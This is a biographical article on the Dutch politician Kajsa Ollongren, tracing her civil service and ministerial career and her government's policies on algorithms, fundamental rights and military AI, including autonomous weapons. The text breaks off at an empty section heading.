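# Kajsa Ollongren: from the Dutch civil service to Minister of Defence and military AI governance

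## How did Kajsa Ollongren move from the civil service into politics?

Kajsa Ollongren (born in Leiden in 1967) is a Dutch politician and former civil servant. Since 1 September 2026 she has been secretary-general, the top civil servant, of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, according to The Straits Times' *Former Dutch defence minister to lead EU diplomatic service* (2026). She belongs to the social-liberal party D66 and served in two governments under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, as Minister of the Interior from 2017 to 2022 and as Minister of Defence from 2022 to 2024. As defence minister, she co-hosted the first international summit on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence, in The Hague in February 2023.

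Ollongren took her first political office in Amsterdam in June 2014, when she was 47 and had spent 22 years as a civil servant.

### An official's career

Ollongren studied economics at the University of Amsterdam for a year before switching to history, according to the short CV in Neekilappillai's *Een kabinet van wethouders* ("A cabinet of aldermen"), a 2018 interview in the D66 members' magazine. She also took a course in international relations at Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international affairs. From 1996 to 1998, some years into her career, she attended the École nationale d'administration, the school where France trained its senior officials. Warsaw Security Forum's *Kajsa Ollongren* gives those dates and also lists a London Business School course called The Business of AI, which she finished in 2025. She had already left the Ministry of Defence by then, so the course cannot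 have influenced her work there. Her official CV from 2017 lists no technical training.

Ollongren began her career in 1992 at the Ministry of Economic Affairs, where she advised on Central and Eastern Europe. The Soviet bloc had just collapsed, and she developed economic cooperation programmes with several countries in the region, according to Yalta European Strategy's *Kajsa Ollongren*. In her own time she trained young politicians from these new democracies, which is the earliest sign of an interest in party politics. She later headed the ministry's parliamentary affairs section. In 2001 she became director for European integration, and later also deputy director-general for economic policy. Warsaw Security Forum dates the second promotion to 2004, while World Economic Forum's *Kajsa Ollongren* and the D66 magazine date it to 2005. The official biography, Government of the Netherlands'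 *C.V. Kajsa Ollongren*, gives no year.

In 2007 she moved to the Ministry of General Affairs, the Dutch prime minister's department, as deputy secretary-general, and in 2011 she became its secretary-general. A secretary-general is the highest-ranking civil servant in a Dutch ministry, who runs the organisation, advises the minister and normally stays on when the minister leaves. The prime minister chairs the cabinet but cannot give other ministers orders, so the department mostly coordinates between ministries and deals with many of the disputes they cannot settle among themselves.

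The job made Ollongren the prime minister's most senior adviser. According to Warsaw Security Forum, she was also responsible for coordinating the Dutch intelligence services. The civilian service falls under the Minister of the Interior and the military one under the Minister of Defence, so she had dealt with both before she held either ministry. Her influence on policy in these years is much harder to establish. A secretary-general advises in confidence and the prime minister answers for the result, so outsiders have little evidence beyond job titles.

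### D66 and the seat she never won

Ollongren had already run for parliament with D66 in November 2006, while she was a senior official at Economic Affairs. D66, short for Democrats 66 after its founding year, is liberal on personal freedom, strongly pro-European, and more willing than the classical liberals of Rutte's VVD to use the state to widen people's opportunities. She was fifth on the party's list. Dutch parties win seats in proportion to their national vote and fill them mostly in list order. D66 won three seats, and her 3,174 personal votes were too few to move her up the list, so she was not elected.

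The failed candidacy evidently did not harm her career. Within about a year she was at the Ministry of General Affairs, where she spent seven years working closely with the prime minister, first Jan Peter Balkenende, a Christian Democrat, and from October 2010 Rutte. Her own party was in opposition throughout. Dutch officials may belong to parties and stand for election, provided they serve whoever governs.

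She seems never to have held a seat in parliament. Her CV in the magazine lists none, unlike that of her colleague Ingrid van Engelshoven, who had sat briefly in the lower house in 2017. Ollongren stood again for the lower house in 2021, 2023 and 2025, in 80th, 75th and 48th place, and for the European Parliament in 2024, in 34th. In March 2026 she was 49th on the D66 list for the Amsterdam city council and 13th for the committee of the city's central district. She won none of these contests, and can hardly have expected to from most of those positions. Dutch parties often fill the lower end of a list with well-known members who want to show support.

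None of this kept her from high office, because a Dutch minister does not need a seat in parliament and, apart from a short overlap after elections, may not keep one. Similar rules apply in city government, where she entered politics.

### Alderman of Amsterdam

A Dutch city's executive consists of a mayor, whom the national government appoints, and several aldermen. Each alderman has a portfolio and answers for it to the elected city council. The council chooses the aldermen, but in practice each coalition party nominates its own and may choose people from outside the council. In *Profiel wethouder* (2023), a job profile for a later vacancy, the Amsterdam branch of D66 asked for an administrator with a passion for the city and for social-liberal ideas, who would show those ideas in "attitude, behaviour and style of governing".

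Ollongren entered politics through a vacancy created by the municipal elections of March 2014, which made D66 the largest party in Amsterdam. D66 formed an unusual coalition with the VVD and the Socialist Party (SP), and the three parties promised to sell municipal property to pay off debt and to cut spending on office space, purchasing and subsidies. Ollongren left the prime minister's department and in June became an alderman and first deputy mayor, standing in when the mayor was absent. Her portfolio covered economic affairs, the port, Schiphol airport, culture and the arts, historic buildings, local media, the city's shareholdings and the city centre, according to the World Economic Forum.

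Ollongren's work on economic affairs led her to technology policy. In Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam aims to become a top European startup hub*, she recalled that when she arrived, the city had plenty of startups "but no policies or programmes". In January 2015 she launched StartupAmsterdam, a partnership between the city and private companies to attract technical talent and venture capital. City officials and their partners drew up its plan after talking to more than 250 people in the field, according to Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Startup Amsterdam*. One part of the plan, Startup in Residence, had young companies work with city officials on urban problems. That June she travelled to New York to arrange a partnership in which each city would help the other's startups expand, with boot camps for Amsterdam firms entering the American market. She also told Computer Weekly that the city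 planned to suggest tax law changes to the national government, because she thought the tax system was unsuited to companies that take years to make any money.

Some of this was salesmanship. Boris Veldhuijzen van Zanten, co-founder of a technology conference in the city, said in Quartz's *Meet the woman determined to turn Amsterdam into Europe's Silicon Valley* (2015) that he had warned her against inventing new policies. He thought much of what she did was "creating awareness of what's already there".

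The programme aimed to make Amsterdam Europe's third startup hub, behind London and Berlin, and by total startup value the city reached that rank. Global Entrepreneurship Network puts the combined worth of startups founded there since 2000 at €10 billion in 2015 and more than €86 billion in 2020. The city extended the programme for another term, from 2019 to 2022. These figures don't isolate the programme's effect, because technology investment was booming at the time and a good part of the rise must have come from companies that were well established before the programme began, such as the payments firm Adyen, founded in 2006. It seems fair to say that Ollongren gave the city a startup policy when it had none, and that her successors thought it worth keeping. As an alderman, she dealt with technology as a source of jobs and investment, and her work didn't cover what governments or armies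 may do with it.

Her other well-known measure was a ban on new tourist shops in the city centre. About 7.3 million tourists had visited Amsterdam in 2016, and residents complained that souvenir and waffle shops were driving out everything else. On 27 September 2017 the city council adopted a preparatory decision under Dutch planning law, covering the postcode area 1012 (the oldest part of the centre) and a number of other streets. A new zoning plan takes months to write, and a preparatory decision lets the city refuse permits during that time for the kind of shop the plan will forbid. The city published the decision in the Staatscourant on 5 October, as *Voorbereidingsbesluit Centrum* (2017), and it took effect the next day.

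Ollongren told the newspaper Het Parool that the city had prepared its ban on new tourist shops in complete secrecy to prevent a last-minute rush for premises, according to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam brings in ban on new city centre tourist shops* (2017). The ban covered souvenir shops, ticket sellers, bicycle rental and food for immediate consumption. Since no law defines a tourist shop, officials would judge each new shop by its advertising, presentation, range of goods and way of operating. Ollongren defended the ban as economics alderman but credited it to the whole executive, and the council approved it unanimously, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam bans new tourist shops from opening in city center* (2017).

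Fox Business' *Dutch court upholds Amsterdam's ban on new tourist stores* (2018) reports that in December 2018 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the ban did not breach European Union rules. Building owners and tourist companies then challenged the permanent zoning plan, which they thought was discriminatory and bad for property values. NL Times' *Amsterdam allowed to ban more tourist shops in city center* (2020) reports that they lost in April 2020 on every point except that the city had to let one cheese shop open on the Damrak, because the company had been preparing it since long before the ban and the council had known.

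It is less certain whether the centre changed much. Shops that existed before the ban could stay, so the ban could only stop the number from growing. In late 2021 the city had to close a gap in the rules for 165 buildings that fell under more than one zoning plan. DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam changes zoning laws to stop more tourist development* (2021) gives an estimate of as many as 280 tourist shops, the same as Het Parool's four years earlier, so either the number had held steady or nobody had counted again.

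### Acting mayor, then minister

When the city announced the shop ban on 5 October 2017, Ollongren was already doing the mayor's work as well as her own. Eberhard van der Laan, mayor since 2010, had announced that January that he had lung cancer, and she had handled some of his duties for some months, according to IamExpat's *Mayor of Amsterdam resigns after cancer battle*. On 18 September he told residents in a letter that his doctors could do no more, and passed the rest of his duties to her. He died on the day the ban was announced, and she remained acting mayor for three more weeks.

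Two jobs were then open to her. The king's commissioner in the province had to find an interim mayor, and D66 needed ministers because it was about to enter government for the first time since 2006. NL Times' *Deputy Amsterdam mayor eyeing national politics role* (2017) cites Het Parool's sources, who considered her a favourite for both. They thought she had made a very good impression as Van der Laan's stand-in. They also said she was on both D66's and Rutte's wish lists for the cabinet, because Rutte had come to trust her at General Affairs and that trust might help hold a four-party coalition together. The sources were anonymous and spoke during a week of job speculation, and their praise for her few weeks as acting mayor may not count for much. Their point about Rutte is more persuasive, since he had worked with her daily for three years and was now forming a government with her party.

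On 26 October 2017 Ollongren became Minister of the Interior and a deputy prime minister. In December, Jozias van Aartsen of the VVD, a former mayor of The Hague, became interim mayor of Amsterdam. DutchNews.nl's *Jozias van Aartsen is named acting Amsterdam mayor* (2017) reported his appointment.

A few months later Neekilappillai asked her whether she saw herself mainly as a D66 politician or as an administrator. She answered that she was inevitably both. She held the post because D66 had put her forward, but whoever held it also had to serve the general interest, guided by the coalition agreement and, on matters it didn't cover, by their own judgment. She said she would try to be recognisable as a member of D66, and would be even without trying, because she believed in so much of what the party stood for. This was a friendly interview in a party magazine, weeks before local elections,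 so she was unlikely to say that she felt like a civil servant. Still, her answer fits her career, since she had reached each of her political offices by nomination, after long practice in carrying out what other people had agreed.

She also called the new government an "aldermen's cabinet", because so many of its members had governed cities and knew how national decisions affect local ones. She saw both aldermen and ministers as political administrators who answer to elected representatives. But she said an alderman's work is often very concrete, while a minister sometimes has to think about law and policy more abstractly. As an example, she cited her own move from being part of the country's public administration in Amsterdam to being responsible for it as Minister of the Interior.

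## What did she do as Minister of the Interior, and how did AI enter her work?

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations is responsible for the Dutch constitution and elections, the provinces and municipalities, the civil service, the civilian intelligence service and relations with the Caribbean parts of the kingdom. Under Ollongren it was also responsible for housing. Responsibility for the police had moved to the justice ministry in 2010. AI became part of the ministry's work partly through digital government, which Ollongren left to her state secretary (a junior minister), the Christian Democrat Raymond Knops. It also became part of that work because the minister responsible for the constitution coordinates policy on fundamental rights. Nearly all of Ollongren's own letters on AI start from those rights.

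### The intelligence act and the referendum law

Her first big dispute concerned the state's use of data. Under her predecessor, Ronald Plasterk, parliament had passed an intelligence act in July 2017 that let the services intercept internet cable traffic in bulk. Opponents called it the dragnet law. Ollongren had to defend it even though her own party, D66, had voted against it in the lower house. In an advisory referendum on 21 March 2018, 49.4% of voters rejected the act, 46.5% supported it, and the rest cast blank votes. The cabinet kept the act, which took effect on 1 May, but promised to make interception as targeted as possible and tightened the rules on sharing data with foreign services.

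By then she was already abolishing the advisory referendum itself, as the coalition agreement required. Ollongren took the repeal through parliament, which approved it in July 2018. This was awkward for D66, which had long campaigned for referendums, especially because the bill ruled out a referendum on the repeal. She had inherited the intelligence act, and the coalition had agreed on the repeal before she took office, so we can infer little about her own views from either.

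### First letters on algorithms

The ministry was interested in AI before Ollongren's appointment. It had commissioned a report on public values in the digital society from the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, published in 2017. On 9 March 2018, Ollongren sent parliament the cabinet's responses to that report and to another on human rights and robots, according to a list of letters in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

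The ministry also commissioned a study from Utrecht University, *Algoritmes en grondrechten* ("Algorithms and fundamental rights", 2018). Ollongren responded on 28 March 2019, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019) ("Letter from the Minister of the Interior and Kingdom Relations", a title shared by most of her letters to parliament). The researchers examined how big data, connected devices and AI affect privacy, equality, the classic freedoms and procedural rights. They found the most serious problems in equal treatment, because algorithms always carry some bias, and in procedural rights, because people can hardly contest a decision if they cannot see how an authority reached it.

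Ollongren accepted both findings. She named social security, recruitment, insurance and lending among the fields where bias could lead to unjustified distinctions between people. But most of her answer relied on existing law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as religion and ethnicity, requires organisations to assess the risks of some data processing in advance, and lets people see the data held on them. She also cited a 2017 court ruling that public bodies basing decisions on an automated process must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind it, so that the people affected can check and dispute them. She suggested an expiry date for laws that permitted especially intrusive new technologies. Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, was meanwhile considering whether the government's use of big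 data called for further legal safeguards.

### The letter of October 2019

On 8 October 2019 the cabinet sent parliament three documents on AI: a strategic action plan, a letter from Dekker on safeguards for data analysis by the government, and a letter from Ollongren on AI, public values and human rights (*Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2019). Ollongren was the only signatory of her letter, but she also signed on behalf of Knops, Dekker, the Minister of Justice and Security and the State Secretary for Economic Affairs.

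Ollongren argued that respect for human rights should guide the purpose, design and use of AI. She held that the government needed to involve itself only in applications with a clear effect on people or society. She said AI could also strengthen rights, for instance by removing prejudice from a selection process. She acknowledged that rights could conflict with other public interests, such as privacy with fraud prevention. She discussed only "narrow" AI, systems built for one task such as recognising images, because more general systems existed only in theory and experts disagreed about whether and when they would arrive.

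She then went through six rights and values, and an annex described existing policy on each.

| Right or value | Risks she named | Policy she cited |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Biased data, biased design, and error margins that put people in the wrong category | Technical standards; ethical data principles for government |
| Privacy | Demand for ever more data; systems that infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones | Privacy by design; research into AI that needs less data; a study of facial recognition |
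| Freedom of expression | A narrower range of information; algorithms that remove lawful content | Media literacy campaigns; safeguards in the takedown procedure |
| Human dignity | Less human contact as AI takes over conversations | Government services that are never only digital; a request for expert advice |
| Personal autonomy | AI that steers people without their noticing | Planned research into persuasive technology |
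| Fair trial | Opaque algorithms that make it harder for people to defend their rights | Guidelines for public bodies; a "transparency lab" to test them |

The annex is clearest on discrimination. If a company has mostly promoted men, a recruitment algorithm that learns from its records may rate women as less suitable. Even without such bias, a system that classifies people applies findings about groups to individuals, so it will always misclassify some of them. Ollongren took her examples from hiring and lending. Yet in a footnote to another passage, she cited research showing that nearly all the government AI applications examined were forms of predictive analytics, which includes risk scoring. She cited it only to support her point that the government did not use AI to influence behaviour.

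Her new measures were modest. Her ministry would set up a platform where public bodies could share knowledge and coordinate policy, because existing initiatives overlapped or were scattered. She considered the European idea of "human-centred AI" too abstract for developers to apply, so the ministry would also turn it into concrete design principles, starting with non-discrimination. Knops and Dekker would find out whether supervisory authorities were equipped to deal with algorithms. Abroad, the Netherlands would promote AI that strengthens public values. Ollongren thought such AI could become an export product, like wind and solar technology. She considered it too early to judge whether standards and audits worked, let alone to make them compulsory. The ministry had also published a special issue of the Donald Duck comic about AI and fundamental rights. On the annex's last page, she restated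 the Dutch position that weapons must remain under meaningful human control, a subject she would return to at Defence.

Ollongren coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights, while Dekker's letter dealt with transparency and legal protection. Each minister remained responsible for policy and legislation in their own field. This division of tasks limited what Ollongren could do. She could bring ministries together and give them tools, but the Ministry of Finance was responsible for how the tax authority selected people for fraud checks.

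### Amnesty's criticism and the government's reply

Amnesty International wrote to members of parliament on 28 November 2019, before a committee debate on the letter. In *Reactie Amnesty Brief regering AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (2019), it welcomed the intention to prevent human rights violations but called the proposed solutions insufficient. It argued that Ollongren had looked for discrimination in data, algorithms and error margins but overlooked procurement, decision-making and audits. It cited a UN rapporteur's finding that governments use AI disproportionately often for decisions about poor people. Its main demand was a binding human rights test that organisations would have to carry out before buying, designing or using an AI system, and repeat during use.

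Amnesty's summary of the letter was not entirely fair. It listed public dialogue, self-regulation and international negotiation as the letter's solutions, but left out the design principles and the review of supervisors. These would not have bound anyone either, so Amnesty's main objection still holds.

Ollongren could not answer it herself because she was on medical leave from 1 November until 14 April 2020. Knops replaced her as minister. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), the record of the debate on 4 December, only three members of parliament attended. Kees Verhoeven of D66 called his party colleague's letter a big step forward but also wanted a watertight legal framework. Nevin Özütok of the green party GroenLinks put Amnesty's proposal to Knops, who admitted that he had not seen Amnesty's letter. He answered that the GDPR already required a privacy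 assessment whenever an AI application used personal data, so the necessary check was in effect in place. He promised a written reply. Ollongren later described the GDPR duty more narrowly, as applying to high-risk processing.

The reply came from Ollongren's ministry, but she did not sign it. Knops and Dekker sent it on 13 March 2020, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020). They shared Amnesty's concerns about the power of large technology companies and considered existing law robust, but were examining whether discrimination by algorithms required more legislation. They also reported that the Interior ministry was working on a human rights impact assessment for public bodies. This partly met Amnesty's proposal, but they did not commit to making the assessment compulsory.

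### The benefits scandal and the photographed notes

For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021. Because the authority had used a self-learning risk model to look for incorrect applications and fraud, the debate on government algorithms moved from discussing possible risks to discussing harm the state had already done. Members of parliament began to demand a legal framework for AI and a public register of algorithms.

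Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important and neglected aspect of the scandal. Harsh repayment rules and officials' own suspicions caused much of the harm. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority had concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful under existing rules. The rules Ollongren had cited were in force and had not protected these parents in time, which undermines the confidence in existing law expressed in the letters of 2019 and 2020.

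The scandal also led to the most embarrassing episode of her time as minister. After the election of 17 March 2021, she and Annemarie Jorritsma of the VVD began sounding out party leaders about a new coalition. On 25 March, Ollongren learned she had tested positive for COVID-19 and hurried out of the parliament complex with her papers under her arm. A press photographer took a picture in which the top page was legible. One line read "positie Omtzigt, functie elders" ("position Omtzigt, job elsewhere").

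Pieter Omtzigt was a Christian Democrat member of parliament who had done much to expose the benefits scandal. His work often made the cabinet uncomfortable, though it included his own party. The note suggested that the people forming the next government were discussing how to get one of the cabinet's most persistent critics out of parliament. Ollongren and Jorritsma both gave up their roles in the talks that day.

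Rutte told reporters that he had not discussed Omtzigt. On 1 April parliament received the records of the talks, which showed that he had, and that he had raised the possibility of making Omtzigt a minister. Rutte said he had misremembered. He survived a vote of no confidence that night, but every party except his own supported a motion of censure against him. The formation lasted until January 2022 and was the longest in Dutch history. Ollongren remained Minister of the Interior in the caretaker cabinet throughout.

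### Were new legal duties needed?

On 10 June 2021 the cabinet reported on the results of the 2019 letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021). Ollongren signed it with Dekker, Knops and Mona Keijzer, the State Secretary for Economic Affairs, so it is better evidence of the cabinet's position than of Ollongren's own. They explicitly linked their plans to motions that parliament had passed after its inquiry into the benefits scandal.

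The promised design principles against discrimination were ready, and Utrecht University had nearly finished the human rights impact assessment. Both were voluntary. The four listed only the GDPR's data protection assessment as compulsory in their table of standards and tools. The legal force of several others, including the European Commission's draft AI regulation of April 2021, was still undecided.

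The letter ended with eight actions. Among other things, the cabinet would create a legal basis for processing sensitive data, under strict conditions, to prevent discrimination in a model. Without data on ethnicity, for example, it is hard to tell whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group. The cabinet would also propose further legal safeguards if the European regulation did not provide enough, have legal and ethical experts review its guidelines for public bodies, and run a trial with a transparency tool such as an algorithm register. In October, Ollongren was one of five signatories of *Beantwoording schriftelijk overleg BNC-fiches AI en reactie brief Rathenau Instituut* (Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues, 2021), which supported the draft regulation's principle that riskier systems should face stricter requirements.

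Amnesty published its report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, on 26 October 2021 and again recommended a mandatory human rights test. Van Huffelen and Ollongren (2021) forwarded their reply to parliament the same day in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën en de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*. A month later Lisa van Ginneken, a D66 member of parliament, asked whether the European regulation should include such a test and whether the Dutch government should adopt one straight away. She had asked the Minister of Economic Affairs, but Ollongren took the question over because she was responsible for human rights.

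Her answer of 26 November, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021), is the best evidence of her own view. She wrote that she sympathised with the proposal but did not want to develop new instruments while the government was still working out how best to use the existing ones together. She would decide on "additional obligations" only after considering whether all the Dutch and European measures combined gave enough protection. As a caretaker minister, she had reason to leave such a decision to the next cabinet, but her position had hardly changed in the two years since Amnesty first proposed the test.

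She was more definite about risk profiles, which authorities use to select people for extra checks. On 14 December 2021, in another *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021), she responded to a legal framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to the institute, a profile is never justified if it targets a single origin or nationality, if race is the only or decisive criterion, or if it directly distinguishes by race in social protection, including benefits. Parliament had pressed for a complete ban on such criteria. Ollongren concluded that the framework did not require one, and left room for exceptional cases where an authority could show very weighty reasons and prove the distinction necessary. She acknowledged that an authority could almost never do so under European case law. She promised to send the framework to public bodies,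 which were already checking their profiles for unlawful use of origin.

As an example of a difficult case, she cited a ruling from that September in which a court in The Hague allowed the border police to use ethnicity as one indicator when selecting travellers for checks. An appeal court overturned the ruling in February 2023.

When Ollongren left the ministry on 10 January 2022, the question of a mandatory test was still open. She had promised that the cabinet would soon respond to Amnesty's recommendations, and the response came that July in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). In *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), Amnesty still called for a binding human rights test and a ban on using origin in risk profiles.

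## What did she do as Minister of Defence, and what was Dutch policy on military AI under her?

On 10 January 2022, Ollongren left the Interior Ministry and became Minister of Defence in Rutte's fourth cabinet. Like Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert and Ank Bijleveld, who between them had run the Defence Ministry for most of the previous ten years, she had no military background. Critics objected to this, but a Dutch defence minister gets military advice from the chief of defence. Ollongren knew the intelligence services and data protection law, and she soon needed that knowledge because one of the first matters she faced concerned an army unit that had collected data on Dutch citizens without a legal basis.

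### Rearmament and Ukraine

Before she took office, the coalition had already agreed to raise defence spending by €3 billion a year. On 24 February Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that spring the cabinet added another €2 billion a year. Together the increases raised defence spending by about 40%, the largest rise since the Cold War. In June 2022 Ollongren and her state secretary, Christophe van der Maat of the VVD, published their plans for the money in a white paper, *Sterker Nederland, veiliger Europa* ("A stronger Netherlands, a safer Europe"). The plans included six more F-35 fighters, four more Reaper drones and more long-range weapons.

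NATO members agreed in 2014 to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within ten years. The Netherlands spent about 1.4% in 2021, and in June 2024 NATO estimated that it would spend 2.05% that year. Ollongren can take only part of the credit, since the first €3 billion predated her appointment and the invasion created broad support for the rest.

Two days after the invasion, the cabinet promised Ukraine 200 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and 50 anti-tank launchers with 400 rockets. Later in 2022 it gave armoured howitzers from the army's stock. In July 2023 the Netherlands and Denmark took the lead in a coalition of eleven countries to train Ukrainian pilots on the F-16, which the Dutch air force was replacing with the F-35. Rutte announced in August that the Netherlands would also give Ukraine F-16s, and the number promised later rose to 24. The cabinet set aside €2 billion for military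 aid in 2024 and added €1 billion that April.

By then it was a caretaker government, because the coalition had collapsed in July 2023 over asylum policy. On 1 July 2024, the day before she left office, Ollongren told parliament that the export licence for the F-16s was ready.

### The army's data unit

The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) was an army unit that gathered and analysed information from open sources, including social media, to help the authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. It operated from March to November 2020, according to Onderzoekscommissie LIMC's *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"). The army treated it as an experiment in "information-driven operations", the ministry's term for using information faster and more cleverly than an opponent does.

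The newspaper NRC reported on the unit on 16 November 2020. The ministry's data protection officer then investigated whether the unit had complied with the GDPR (Ministerie van Defensie, 2021). One member of the Tweede Kamer accused the ministry of running a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. Dutch forces need a legal basis to act inside the country, such as a request for help from the civil authorities, and nobody appeared to have made such a request.

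All this happened before Ollongren came to Defence. On 1 February 2022, three weeks after taking office, she used the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2022) to order the independent inquiry that her party colleague Salima Belhaj had called for in a motion. She hoped to have the report before the summer, but finding a chair took until about then. On 1 July she announced, in another *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2022), that the inquiry would be led by Harm Brouwer, a former chair of the committee that supervises the intelligence services, who chose the other members himself.

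The Brouwer commission examined the decision to set up LIMC and how the unit had worked. It stressed that experiments of this kind had to comply with the law and needed additional ethical and legal rules. Ollongren sent the report to parliament on 13 January 2023 and wrote in her cover letter that the ministry must and would draw important lessons from it (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2023). Her officials had advised in an internal note four days earlier that the response had no direct legal consequences (Ministerie van Defensie, *Nota Reactie op rapport commissie Brouwer*, 2023). Any such consequences would depend on a later discussion of the rules under which Defence operates.

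### The strategy for data science and AI

Officials had already drafted a strategy for data science and AI when Brouwer reported. The ministry's chief information officer described the drafting in Ministerie van Defensie's *Nota Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, an internal note of 17 May 2023, and asked Ollongren and Van der Maat to sign the covering letter. Van der Maat received the first version on 10 October 2022. Officials incorporated his comments and sent the strategy to both of them on 9 November. At a briefing in December, the two decided to present it jointly.

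After Ollongren's comments and the February 2023 summit on military AI, officials revised the text again. They moved the main themes forward and updated the passages on legal and policy rules, which brought the strategy closer to the Brouwer report. After a last briefing in April, they made small changes to the foreword and replaced some photographs. The chief information officer did not record what Ollongren had asked for, so her influence on the strategy is hard to trace. The summit's closing statement included an invitation for countries to write such strategies, but the Dutch draft dated from four months earlier.

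In its *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, the Dutch Ministry of Defence aimed to be using AI responsibly by 2027, in the office and in operations, and to turn information into decisions faster. The ministry acknowledged that nobody had settled who owned which data or who was responsible for its quality, that units relied on their own local analysis platforms, and that specialists were scarce. The AI already in use was mostly small-scale, such as maintenance planning in the air force and navy and image recognition in the army and military police.

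The ministry chose five fields for applying AI: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and maintenance, administration, and safety at work. Most of this is far removed from weapons. In logistics, for instance, software would predict when a vehicle needs repair from its use, the terrain and the weather, instead of relying on fixed intervals or experience as planners had done. In decision support, AI would process data from aircraft, drones and vehicles. It would contribute mainly to the first three steps of the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so the ministry expected it to help with decisions as well as supply facts.

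Most of the safeguards involved checking and recording. The ministry planned standards for auditing algorithms, guidelines for documenting how they work and the choices their makers made, and a system for verifying, validating and accrediting AI before use. Software inside operational systems would need continuous checks, and users would be able to report faults. Soldiers would learn to interpret uncertain predictions. The ministry also wanted to study how to counter an opponent's AI, and to take a leading role in international standards.

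Ollongren and Van der Maat sent parliament the strategy on 8 June 2023 and reported the first steps in their letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2023). The ministry was building a highly classified network for sharing and processing data. It had written a policy on algorithms and was setting up supervision with its data protection officer and security authority. It was also investing in a data science centre with its own professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy.

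The plan is hard to check. The ministry published no budgets or deadlines for the individual measures, and it left the detailed roadmap out of the strategy because the roadmap would keep changing. The two ministers also wrote that Defence was preparing for the European AI regulation, but the European Commission's draft already excluded systems made solely for military purposes, so the safeguards for AI in combat would have to come from the ministry's own rules and the law of war.

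The ministry wrote that people would remain responsible for setting the goals of missions that use unmanned systems, and the ethical and legal limits. It did not promise that a person would approve each attack. The central question in the debate on autonomous weapons is whether a person should have to.

### The advice on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Governments disagree about most of the wording of such definitions. The Dutch position developed from the advice of two councils, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV). The councils use a narrower definition, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets that match programmed characteristics after people have decided to deploy it, and nobody can stop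 the attack.

In AIV/CAVV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2021), published that December, the councils separated fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones. They used a scale with five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The system suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The system selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
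4. The system selects and attacks, but a person can overrule it.
5. The system selects and attacks without further human intervention, following goals that people set beforehand.

Only a weapon at the fifth level is fully autonomous, and the councils argued that such a weapon cannot be lawful. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. A machine cannot apply these rules by itself, and at the fifth level no person is there to apply them. The councils had already reached this conclusion in 2015, but in 2021 they went further and advised the Netherlands to actively seek an explicit ban.

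The councils wanted to regulate partially autonomous weapons, starting from "meaningful human control". In essence, this means that the people who decide on an attack must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge whether using it is lawful. The councils also urged the government to invest in such weapons, because a person reacts too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile.

The distinction is hard to apply. The government's advisory councils classed the Reaper drone as partially autonomous, although a crew flies it remotely. Ollongren later told parliament that it was not even semi-autonomous. This disagreement over a drone the air force already had suggests that a treaty definition would be difficult.

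### The cabinet's response

The Netherlands had long opposed fully autonomous weapons without campaigning for a treaty against them. In *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021), Ollongren's predecessor Henk Kamp repeated that the cabinet rejected their development and use in advance. The new cabinet went further on 17 June 2022, when Ollongren and Wopke Hoekstra, the Christian Democrat foreign minister, accepted "in full" the advice to seek a ban, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022).

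The ministers set several conditions. The definition had to be broad enough to have a real effect without outlawing the Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, or the Patriot air defence system. The countries developing autonomous weapons would have to take part, and Defence had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The ministers also declined to define meaningful human control, because the control a weapon needs depends on the situation. Shooting down a missile over the open sea, for example, requires less control than fighting in a crowded city.

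By the end of the letter, the ministers had redefined the ban to cover weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law, with regulation for the rest. The councils would have seen no difference, since they thought no fully autonomous weapon could comply. But the redefined ban depends on whether a weapon can comply with the law rather than on whether it lacks human control, and using a weapon that cannot comply is already illegal. Such a ban adds something only if countries also agree which weapons it covers, and the ministers had named two that it must not cover.

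### Objections from both sides

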